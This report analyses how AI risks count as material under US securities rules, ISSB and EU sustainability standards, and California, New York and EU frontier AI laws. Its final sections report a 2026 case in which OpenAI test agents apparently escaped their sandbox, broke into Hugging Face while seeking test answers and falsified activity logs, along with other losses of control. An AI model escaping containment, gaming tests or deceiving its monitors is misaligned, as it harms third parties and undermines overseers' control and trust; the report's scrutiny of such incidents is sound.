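The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. The figures were 60% and 0% for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta. The results barely changed when the researchers dated incidents differently or also counted companies that had supplied only a component, such as the model inside another company's product.

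The 2% figure is more fragile because it depends on narrow categories. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24, the missed share of social harms fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. When they accepted a warning about any AI harm, the missed shares were 33% for social harms and 20% for system failures. They defend the narrow categories by arguing that investors learn nothing about damage to the news media from a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers. That is a fair defense, and companies missed a larger share of social harms at every level of detail. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how finely the risks are sorted.

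Many of the warnings that counted as disclosure were vague. Two AI coders compared 94 incidents in the best-covered group with the matching warnings. One judged that 46 warnings described the harm for the same kind of AI system, 43 were general, and 5 did not match. One of the general warnings was Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed", which the study matched to false answers by the company's Bing chatbot in early 2023.

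AI models also did most of the classification. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the researchers compared its work with a human's on 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. Agreement was high, at 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The incident databases are a more serious limitation. Because they rely on news coverage, they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and omit any incident a company kept quiet.

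Anthropic and OpenAI are absent from the filings, so the findings mainly describe how Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft have disclosed AI risks. Those five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents.

### What the studies can show about materiality

None of these studies measures materiality directly. If a company never disclosed the type of risk behind an incident, it may have judged correctly that no reasonable investor would care. Or it may have broken the rules, or covered the risk with a general warning about lawsuits or product defects that didn't mention AI. Allmendinger and colleagues could not tell these cases apart without data on what the incidents cost.

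Disclosed AI risks are hard to interpret. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. AI is unlikely to have become material to six times as many companies in two years. Some of the rise must reflect wider use of AI, but some probably comes from lawyers copying each other's warnings.

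Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Early research found that companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the warnings were informative. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance that led companies to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and a later study found that the link between disclosure and breaches had weakened. If every company warns about AI, the warnings won't help investors identify the riskier ones.

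Share prices could provide more direct evidence, because they show whether investors reacted. *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Tianqi Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. One explanation is that investors had already taken the warning into account, which would mean that the warnings carry real information.

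Company size could instead explain the small price reactions. The companies that disclose the most AI risks include some of the largest in the world, and a single incident is unlikely to move their share prices whether or not they warned about it. A small reaction also shows at most that investors expected to lose little, and the incident could still have harmed other people.

The studies are most useful as evidence about kinds of harm. The prediction that harm to others will eventually show up in a company's filings looks reasonable for system failures, but it has failed so far for social harms, even at companies that disclose other AI risks freely. Fraud falls in between. The researchers classed 42% of scams that used a company's AI as missed, though investors might be expected to care about them. They suggest that the victims bear most of the cost, partly because American law largely shields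 platforms from liability for what their users post.

Studies of past incidents cannot show whether companies properly disclose the risk of low-probability catastrophes, where the investor tests fail, because incident databases do not include disasters that have never happened. The closest available evidence is the text of companies' risk warnings, which for frontier labs now means mainly Anthropic's prospectus.

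Some evidence suggests that disclosure in financial filings can reduce harm when the rules ask for specific facts. Since 2010, American law has required listed mining companies to report their mines' safety violations and deaths in their SEC filings, whether or not these are material to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that injuries fell after the change. Unlike the mining rule, which requires a record of what went wrong at each mine, Item 105 lets an AI company warn of possible problems in general terms.

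## How ISSB and EU rules decide what is material

Many countries have separate standards for reporting social and environmental risks. One set comes from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation created in 2021. Most countries outside the United States use the foundation's accounting standards. Like the SEC, the ISSB writes its rules for investors. The European Union's standards add a second test, under which a company must report serious harm to people who have no money in it.

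### The two steps in IFRS S1

ISSB's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2023) covers all sustainability risks, including those that have no specialized standard. A company first identifies the risks that "could reasonably be expected to affect the entity's prospects", meaning its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. It then decides which information about those risks is material. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors.

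The first step excludes some harms entirely. If a lab's chatbot drives local newspapers out of business and this never costs the lab anything, the standard doesn't cover that harm. The second step narrows what the lab must disclose about the risks that remain. Suppose a lab knows its model could help attackers shut down a power grid. This risk passes the first step because an attack could lead to lawsuits or a ban. At the second step, the lab might decide that investors need to know that its safeguards failed in a test, but not which grid software the testers used.

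A company must use the reasonable and supportable information that it can get without undue cost or effort, but it doesn't have to search exhaustively for risks. Anything it already uses to run its business or manage its risks counts as available. ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* adds that a company may not disregard information it already has. A lab that has tested whether its models could help with biological weapons must therefore consider the results, even if it then concludes that investors don't need to see them.

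### Unlikely events with large effects

IFRS S1 contains no numerical thresholds, because the ISSB regards materiality as specific to each company. For an uncertain event, the company considers how the event could change the amount, timing and uncertainty of its future cash flows, and how likely each outcome is. This is close to the American probability-magnitude test.

The standard also requires a company to consider whether information about "low-probability and high-impact outcomes" is material, either alone or in combination. The ISSB gives the example of a company whose supply chain could fail for several reasons. Each reason may be too unlikely to matter to investors, even though the total risk of failure does.

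A lab applying IFRS S1 therefore can't ignore a catastrophe just because it is unlikely. But the lab assesses impact by the effect on its own cash flows, so the ceiling on shareholders' losses still applies.

Events many years away are usually less material than similar events expected soon. The ISSB makes an exception for subjects that investors scrutinize closely, where information may be material whatever the size or timing of the effects. For now, this exception probably rarely applies to extinction risk, because professional investors seem to care little about it.

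A company can leave out figures for a risk's financial effects if they would be too uncertain to be useful, but it must explain why and describe the effects in words. Most labs could probably use this exemption for AI catastrophes. However, they couldn't omit a material risk for being commercially sensitive, because IFRS S1 allows that only for opportunities.

### Where companies must apply IFRS S1

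The ISSB's standards take effect only where governments or regulators adopt them. By July 22, 2026, 35 jurisdictions had done so on a mandatory or voluntary basis, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026) lists Chile, Mexico, Qatar, Taiwan and Türkiye among the places where some companies must already apply IFRS S1 or a local version.

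The headline number overstates how much other places have adopted. Singapore and Hong Kong are starting with climate information only. Australia's standard-setter, the AASB (2024), announced a mandatory climate standard but a voluntary version of IFRS S1. In June 2026, Brazil dropped mandatory reporting for listed companies, which can now either report or explain why they don't. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *UK SRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2026), published in February, is nearly identical to IFRS S1, and the UK has consulted on reporting rules that would apply to listed companies from January 2027.

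The United States has not adopted the standards, so Anthropic does not have to apply them as an American listed company. IFRS S1 may reach AI developers in Asia first. Alibaba and Tencent both build general-purpose models and have shares listed in Hong Kong. Deloitte expects the largest companies there to have to apply a local version of IFRS S1 from 2028, though the date is not yet certain. Japan's rules cover companies on Tokyo's main market with an average market value of at least 1 trillion yen, including SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. Since IFRS S1 treats a company's investments as part of its value chain, SoftBank would have to consider how an accident at OpenAI could affect SoftBank.

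### The EU's rules for investors

EU securities laws also apply to companies that offer shares to the public in the EU or list them on an EU market. Under the Prospectus Regulation, a company may include in its prospectus only risk factors that are specific to it or its securities and material to an informed investment decision. It judges materiality by the probability of each risk and the expected size of its negative effect. It then sorts the risks into a few categories and orders those in each category in line with that judgment. It may also rate each risk as low, medium or high. A 2024 amendment bans generic risk factors and those that serve only as disclaimers.

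Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to decide how a threat to humanity compares with its other risks, a decision that Item 105 let it avoid. But since the rules measure a risk's size by its effect on the company or its securities, human extinction could rank no higher than any other event that leaves shareholders with nothing.

Between prospectuses, the Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, though it permits some delays. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the price of the company's securities. Information about a future event is precise enough only if the event "may reasonably be expected to occur".

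The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), a case about the early departure of the carmaker's chief executive. The court held that the event must have a realistic prospect of occurring, and that a larger potential effect on the share price doesn't lower the likelihood required. This differs from *Basic*, where a big enough event can be material even if it is improbable. A catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.1% would not meet the European standard, but a test result showing that a model could cause one might, because the result is a fact that already exists. The lab would then have to publish the result if it was likely to move the share price.

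### Double materiality in the European standards

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards use double materiality, which combines a financial test similar to the one in IFRS S1 with an impact test that has its own criteria. The European Commission adopted the revised version on July 3, 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to object, extendable by two more, according to Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026).

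For harm that has already happened, materiality depends on severity. For harm that might happen, it depends on severity and likelihood. Severity has three characteristics:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is.
- **Scope** is how widespread it is, for example how many people it affects.
- **Irremediable character** is how hard it is to restore the victims or the environment to their earlier condition.

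A harm can be severe without rating high on all three characteristics (scale, scope and irremediability). If one teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it, the scope is small, but the harm is as grave as possible and irreversible. EFRAG's revised *ESRS 1* lets a company stop its analysis once it can conclude that an impact is severe, without examining each characteristic separately.

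For potential human rights harms, severity takes precedence over likelihood. This rule comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A company can't use a low probability to dismiss a very severe threat to people's lives, health or freedom. None of the investor tests has such a rule. An investor can reasonably weigh a small chance of a large loss against a large chance of a gain, but people who might be killed by a company's activities don't receive the gains.

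The rule doesn't specify how unlikely a harm must be before a company can ignore it, but likelihood does limit where a company must look for harms. Under the revised text, a company need not assess every possible impact and should focus on areas where material ones are "deemed likely to arise". A bakery could leave out bioterrorism on these grounds, but a frontier lab would find that hard to do, because the standards list a company's own risk management among the usual sources for the assessment, and leading labs already test their models for biological dangers.

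Readers face a greater danger if the lab assesses the subject too broadly. The revised standards encourage a "top-down" approach, in which a company can conclude from its business model that a whole topic is material without assessing each impact. A lab might decide that harm to users is material, report on privacy and addiction, and never examine rare catastrophes that fall under the same topic. The company must look more closely if doing so could reasonably be expected to change its conclusion about the topic, but a closer look would not change the conclusion if the topic is already material.

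The European standards are also more lenient than IFRS S1 about withholding information. New provisions let companies omit some information in certain circumstances, including when disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position. A lab might try to use this to leave out test results that would embarrass it with customers.

### Which companies the European standards cover

The EU cut the number of companies covered before it simplified the standards. The original law applied to most EU companies with more than 250 employees and €50 million in turnover. After the changes of 2025 and 2026, it applies from financial year 2027 to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and to foreign companies of that size listed on an EU regulated market. Some of the largest companies were already reporting under the earlier rules and must generally keep doing so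 for 2025 and 2026, but member states can exempt those below the new thresholds.

Neither Anthropic, an American company listed on Nasdaq, nor OpenAI, which has no listed shares, appears to meet these conditions. A lab's European subsidiary might meet them. Google's main Irish company has thousands of employees and far more than €450 million in turnover, so it seems to qualify, though it's unclear how much its report would reveal about models developed by its American parent. Mistral, a French AI developer, would have to report once it exceeded both thresholds.

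A separate rule for non-EU groups starts with financial year 2028. It covers groups with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU that also have an EU subsidiary or branch with turnover above €200 million. The €450 million threshold is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so the company almost certainly exceeds it. Anthropic and OpenAI both serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, which could easily exceed the €200 million threshold. Both labs will therefore probably have to report, but not until 2029.

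The rules for non-EU groups are still in draft. EFRAG's *ESRS-40a Exposure Draft* (2026), published in July, has sections on affected communities, consumers and business conduct. The underlying directive requires these groups to report mainly on their impacts rather than on risks to their own business. This would add impact materiality to the investor tests an American lab already faces at home.

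### An engineered pandemic under both standards

Suppose the trillion-dollar lab from the earlier examples discovers that its new model could help a skilled person create a dangerous virus. The lab estimates a 0.1% chance each year that this causes a pandemic, which would kill 10 million people and do $10 trillion of damage. These numbers are illustrative, and a real lab would be much less confident in its estimates.

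Under IFRS S1, the risk passes the first step because a pandemic traced to the model could destroy the company. At the second step, the shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. The lab could argue that this is too small to influence an investor, but it must also consider the pandemic in combination with other unlikely events that would affect the business in a similar way, such as by forcing the lab to withdraw its main model.

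| What could force the lab to withdraw its main model | Chance in a given year |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the model to cause a pandemic | 0.1% |
| Someone uses the model for a major cyberattack | 1% |
| Someone steals the model | 2% |
| An AI agent causes several deaths | 1% |
| A government bans the model after a safety test | 1% |
| At least one of these happens | 5.0% |

The total assumes that the events are independent. A 5% chance of losing the main product would probably matter to investors, so the lab should disclose it. However, the pandemic accounts for only about a fiftieth of this risk. The lab could warn that misuse, theft, accidents or regulation might force it to withdraw a model, without mentioning a pandemic.

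IFRS S1 prohibits companies from combining dissimilar items if this obscures material information. An investor could argue that a lab should describe a pandemic and a stolen model separately, because the pandemic would destroy the lab while the theft might cost it a year's profits. That argument works only if information about the pandemic is material to investors on its own. Even if it is, the 10 million deaths matter only through their effect on the lab's cash flows.

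The European assessment starts with the harm to victims. The standards don't require numerical scores, but companies often use them. The next table scores the pandemic and two ordinary harms from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Severity is the average of the first three scores. This lab then multiplies severity by likelihood, as many risk assessments do, and treats a result of 10 or more as material.

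| Harm | Scale | Scope | Irremediable character | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone cause a pandemic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A hiring tool unfairly rejects job applicants | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A chatbot insults its users | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Multiplication alone makes the insults material but not the pandemic, which is absurd because the pandemic's expected death toll is 10,000 people a year. This happens because the scores compress the differences. A pandemic that kills 10 million people scores only two and a half times as high for severity as an insult, while the nearly certain insults score five times as high for likelihood.

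A pandemic threatens the rights to life and health, and its severity score is the highest possible. Under the human rights rule, the lab therefore can't dismiss it because of its likelihood score of 1. The pandemic is material, and the lab must report on it whether or not shareholders would lose anything.

The lab could reply that the terrorist, not the company, would be violating the victims' rights. This argument is weak, because the standards cover harm in a company's downstream value chain as well as in its own operations, and the model would have helped to cause the deaths. A better argument is that the terrorist could have succeeded without the model. If the model raised the chance of a pandemic only from 0.1% to 0.101%, the lab's contribution would be 100 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000, though the severity score would still be 5.

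If severity always prevails over likelihood, a one-in-a-billion chance of a pandemic is as material as a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a lab could end up reporting every disaster anyone can imagine. The European standards avoid this mainly by calling for reasonable and supportable information. A lab has such information if it has seen its model give useful advice on laboratory work, but not if its only source is fiction. Materiality then depends on the quality of the evidence, which is easier to check than a tiny probability.

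The report might still disappoint safety researchers. The lab would have to explain how it oversees and manages the risk, and provide any material metrics and targets. It would have to publish a test result only if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors or other readers, such as unions and civil society groups. The standards also don't require the lab to reduce the risk. *ESRS 1* states that they "do not mandate behaviour" other than reporting.

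### Applying the standards to AI

AI is not the topic of any standard from the EU, the ISSB or the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which publishes widely used voluntary standards on companies' impacts. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, wrote its July 2026 draft, *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, to fill this gap.

Under the draft, companies keep the definition of materiality in whichever law or standard they already follow, and they face no new reporting requirements. The recommendations suggest what to consider in four areas: governance, strategy, the management of impacts and risks, and metrics and targets. ISSB and European standards use the same structure, so a company could add the answers to its existing report.

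Under some of the suggestions, a company would consider disclosing specific information, such as what share of its revenue comes from high-risk uses, how contracts divide liability between it and its customers, and whether its board signs off on AI risk assessments. One question especially relevant to frontier labs is which thresholds trigger the board's attention, intervention by executives, or public disclosure. A lab that answered it would be publishing its own materiality threshold.

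The draft suggests ranking impacts by scope, scale and remediability, which match the European severity criteria. It adds that companies may also consider likelihood and their own tolerance for risk. It omits the European rule that severity takes precedence over likelihood for human rights harms. A company that must use the European standards must still follow that rule, but a company that uses only the draft could multiply severity by likelihood and leave out the pandemic because it is unlikely.

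The draft also covers all companies that use AI, from hospitals to retailers, which makes it less useful for catastrophic risk. Its examples of high-risk applications include critical infrastructure, policing and mental health advice, but not help with making biological weapons. Under the draft, companies should pay special attention to unknown risks and risks with incomplete information, but it offers no method for deciding when such a risk is material.

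Partnership on AI's analysis of audiences suggests that one report may never be enough. It considers investors, civil society and regulators primary audiences for European sustainability statements, but expects safety researchers to make limited use of them. It does consider those researchers a primary audience for model and system cards. The annual report could still summarize the cards' most serious findings, which companies' formal reports have so far left out.

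### Objections to double materiality

The most common complaint is cost. EFRAG cut the number of mandatory data points by 61% and estimated that companies' reporting costs would fall by an average of 34% over five years, saving €3.7 billion in total. The savings rise to about €4.7 billion when suppliers and other business partners are included. These figures imply that companies covered by the standards would still spend about €7 billion over five years. The estimates are for EFRAG's draft, not the version the Commission adopted. The accounting network Grant Thornton doubts whether the savings will be as large as the Commission expects.

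Cost is a weak objection for a frontier lab, though a reasonable one for a medium-sized manufacturer that must collect data from hundreds of suppliers. Anthropic earns about €450 million in revenue every few days, and it already pays for the tests that would show whether its models pose a severe danger. Reporting the results would cost little in comparison, though the lawyers' time and the loss of secrecy matter too.

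Critics also argue that two tests produce too much reporting. A company that has to consider everyone it affects could fill hundreds of pages, and readers would miss the few items that matter. To prevent this, the revised standards prohibit most immaterial information, and under them companies are supposed to serve groups of users rather than every individual. Fear of lawsuits produced 69,800 words in Anthropic's prospectus under an investor test, which suggests that double materiality isn't the main cause of long reports.

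The objection that scoring is subjective is harder to answer. In the pandemic example, the result depended on whether the lab multiplied severity by likelihood or put severity first, and on the lab's choice of 10 as the cut-off. A lab that wanted to leave out the hiring tool could lower the tool's likelihood score from 4 to 3, which would reduce the product from 12 to 9, below the cut-off. The standards also permit a purely qualitative assessment, so readers may not see a score they could dispute.

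Defenders can reply that the reasonable-investor test is subjective too, and that European companies must explain how they made their assessment and have an outside firm check the report. But the check provides only limited assurance, and the EU has dropped its plan for a possible move to a stricter standard. An accountant can confirm that the lab followed its own method but can rarely judge whether a model could help make a virus. For catastrophic harms, the European test may require less judgment than the investor tests. People disagree widely about how likely an engineered pandemic is, but hardly anyone would dispute that it would be severe.

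The lack of an AI topic makes companies' reports hard to compare. The European standards address such gaps by requiring a company to write its own disclosures on any material subject they don't cover well enough. Two labs could both comply even if one reported how often its safeguards fail and the other described its values. They must consider comparability with others in their sector, but a sector with only a few labs has little established practice to follow.

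General standards have had discouraging results so far. Partnership on AI reviewed 50 large companies' reports up to July 2025 and found that 84% covered the risk of breaking laws and regulations, while 6% covered AI's effects on national or global security. Many companies listed risks such as bias and inaccuracy without saying how severe or likely they were. Most of these reports predate the revised European standards, and not every topic is material to every company. Even so, the companies with the most to disclose seem unlikely to set demanding disclosure requirements for themselves.

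A detailed AI standard could be out of date before the first companies used it. The ISSB's industry standards for technology companies date from 2018. In July 2026, its staff recommended further work on the technology and communications standards, partly because of AI, and the board is considering changes to six of them. Any new AI disclosures in those standards would still be intended for investors.

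## Thresholds in frontier AI safety laws

California, New York and the EU have set thresholds specifically for frontier models. Their laws cover death, injury and damage regardless of who suffers them, and most of the reports they require go to officials. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

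### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its stricter duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes:

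- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

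These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, no single incident would have killed more than 50 people. If a criminal used a model to plan each step of a cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage, the attack would have had human oversight, so it probably would not count either.

SB 53 doesn't define "material". In securities law, the word refers to what a reasonable investor would consider important, but the act is meant to inform state officials and the public. A court would have to decide whose judgment to use instead of the investor's.

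Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
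4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, even if no incident has occurred. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

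Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public sees little of them. The office can share incident reports with other parts of government, and from January 1, 2027, it must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about them. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, though they may redact trade secrets and security details.

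SB 53 also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers are subject to them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

### New York's RAISE Act

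New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

The amendment brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically, so New York also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Both states require the same four items in an incident report, which IRMI lists as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Neither law requires the company to estimate how much worse the incident could have been.

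The main difference is that New York allows 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days. The deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes Hochul's memo from the original signing, in which she described the 72 hours as starting when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If officials apply the deadline that way, a company that takes three weeks to make that determination could still report on time. California's 15 days start at discovery, though a company could also argue about when it discovered that an incident qualified.

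Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The department can pass them to other authorities, including the attorney general, and will issue its own annual report starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

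The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty threshold. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must have a "significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

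High-impact capabilities are hard to measure, so the EU AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

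A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough, whereas California's second trigger seems to require a disaster on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. However, California law counts a single death or injury if it results from loss of control or tampering with model weights.

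The act leaves the exact deadlines to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, can use the code to show that they comply with the act. The code's safety and security chapter sets the deadline according to the kind of harm.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
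| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it ends.

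One likely reason a cyberattack has a shorter reporting deadline than a death is that the attack can keep spreading, so an early report gives others time to protect themselves.

The code requires companies to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each new model's systemic risks and safeguards. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Neither the act nor the code requires them to publish incident reports.

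### How these thresholds differ from investor tests

The American laws set their thresholds in absolute figures, not relative to company size. A cyberattack that does $1.2 billion of damage exceeds SB 53's threshold whether the lab is worth $2 billion or $2 trillion.

SB 53 also doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares, the loss that shareholders care about most, as lost or damaged property. If a competitor's cheaper model cut a lab's market value by $300 billion, investors would certainly consider the loss material, but none of it would count toward the act's $1 billion threshold. The exclusion also means that a minor accident doesn't become a catastrophe under the act just because it causes a stock market panic.

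Because these laws count harm to anyone, they set no upper limit on the harm that counts. A pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage would count in full, including damage the lab could never pay for. But the laws use size only to decide whether a risk qualifies as catastrophic. The risk that a model kills 51 people and the risk that it kills 51 million both qualify, and SB 53 sets the same reporting deadlines for both.

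Officials can also act on different information than investors can. An investor can mainly buy or sell, while an emergency office can warn hospitals or ask other labs whether their models have the same flaw. To do so, the office needs technical details that would mean little to most shareholders and might help attackers if made public. Confidential reporting is therefore easier to defend here than in securities law, though outside researchers then cannot check whether a lab reported everything it should have.

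### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking when agents left the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets.

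Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI first publicly acknowledged a role on July 21. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear from this statement whether they included the AI Office.

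At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The incident clearly did not meet three of California's four triggers, but the fourth is harder to rule out than the state's answer suggests.

| Trigger | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53: tampering with model weights that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt. |
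| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because the reported damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
| SB 53: loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was reported hurt. |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | Arguably, because the agents falsified some of their activity logs. |
| New York's RAISE Act | It was not yet in force. |
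| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, unless the AI Act's exemption for research applies. |

SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply if the agents falsified their logs to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The remaining question would be whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test are a long way from killing 50 people. California could reply that hundreds of agents had just attacked a real company without OpenAI noticing.

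Snow also spoke about two weeks before OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed reports. The Office of Emergency Services later defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Officials might have heard the news before they received an SB 53 report. Even if OpenAI had discovered its role on July 16, the report would not have been due until July 31, ten days after the company's announcement. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 19, and the EU code's five-day deadline on July 21.

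A broader trigger would have mattered more for incidents that OpenAI didn't announce. Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, another incident the company had not disclosed.

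OpenAI also controlled what outsiders could examine. It gave investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to records from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report still revealed a great deal, but a company that can set such terms decides which parts of an incident become public.

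Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents. Anthropic described its models' break-ins in its prospectus, so in this case the test of what matters to investors led to a disclosure that the safety law didn't require.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances, and neither requires 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

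The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. SB 53 covers a foreseeable accident only if the harm it might cause is catastrophic. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. This argument resembles the half-truth rule in securities law, except that the people allegedly misled are users and the general public rather than investors.

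According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Such delays weaken any reporting deadline that starts at discovery, because a company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report on time.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state served a subpoena on September 30 and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI. Officials can subpoena information that falls below a reporting threshold, but they first need to know there is something to investigate.

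OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the company's response "extensive and transparent" and said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major lab has identified. The spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

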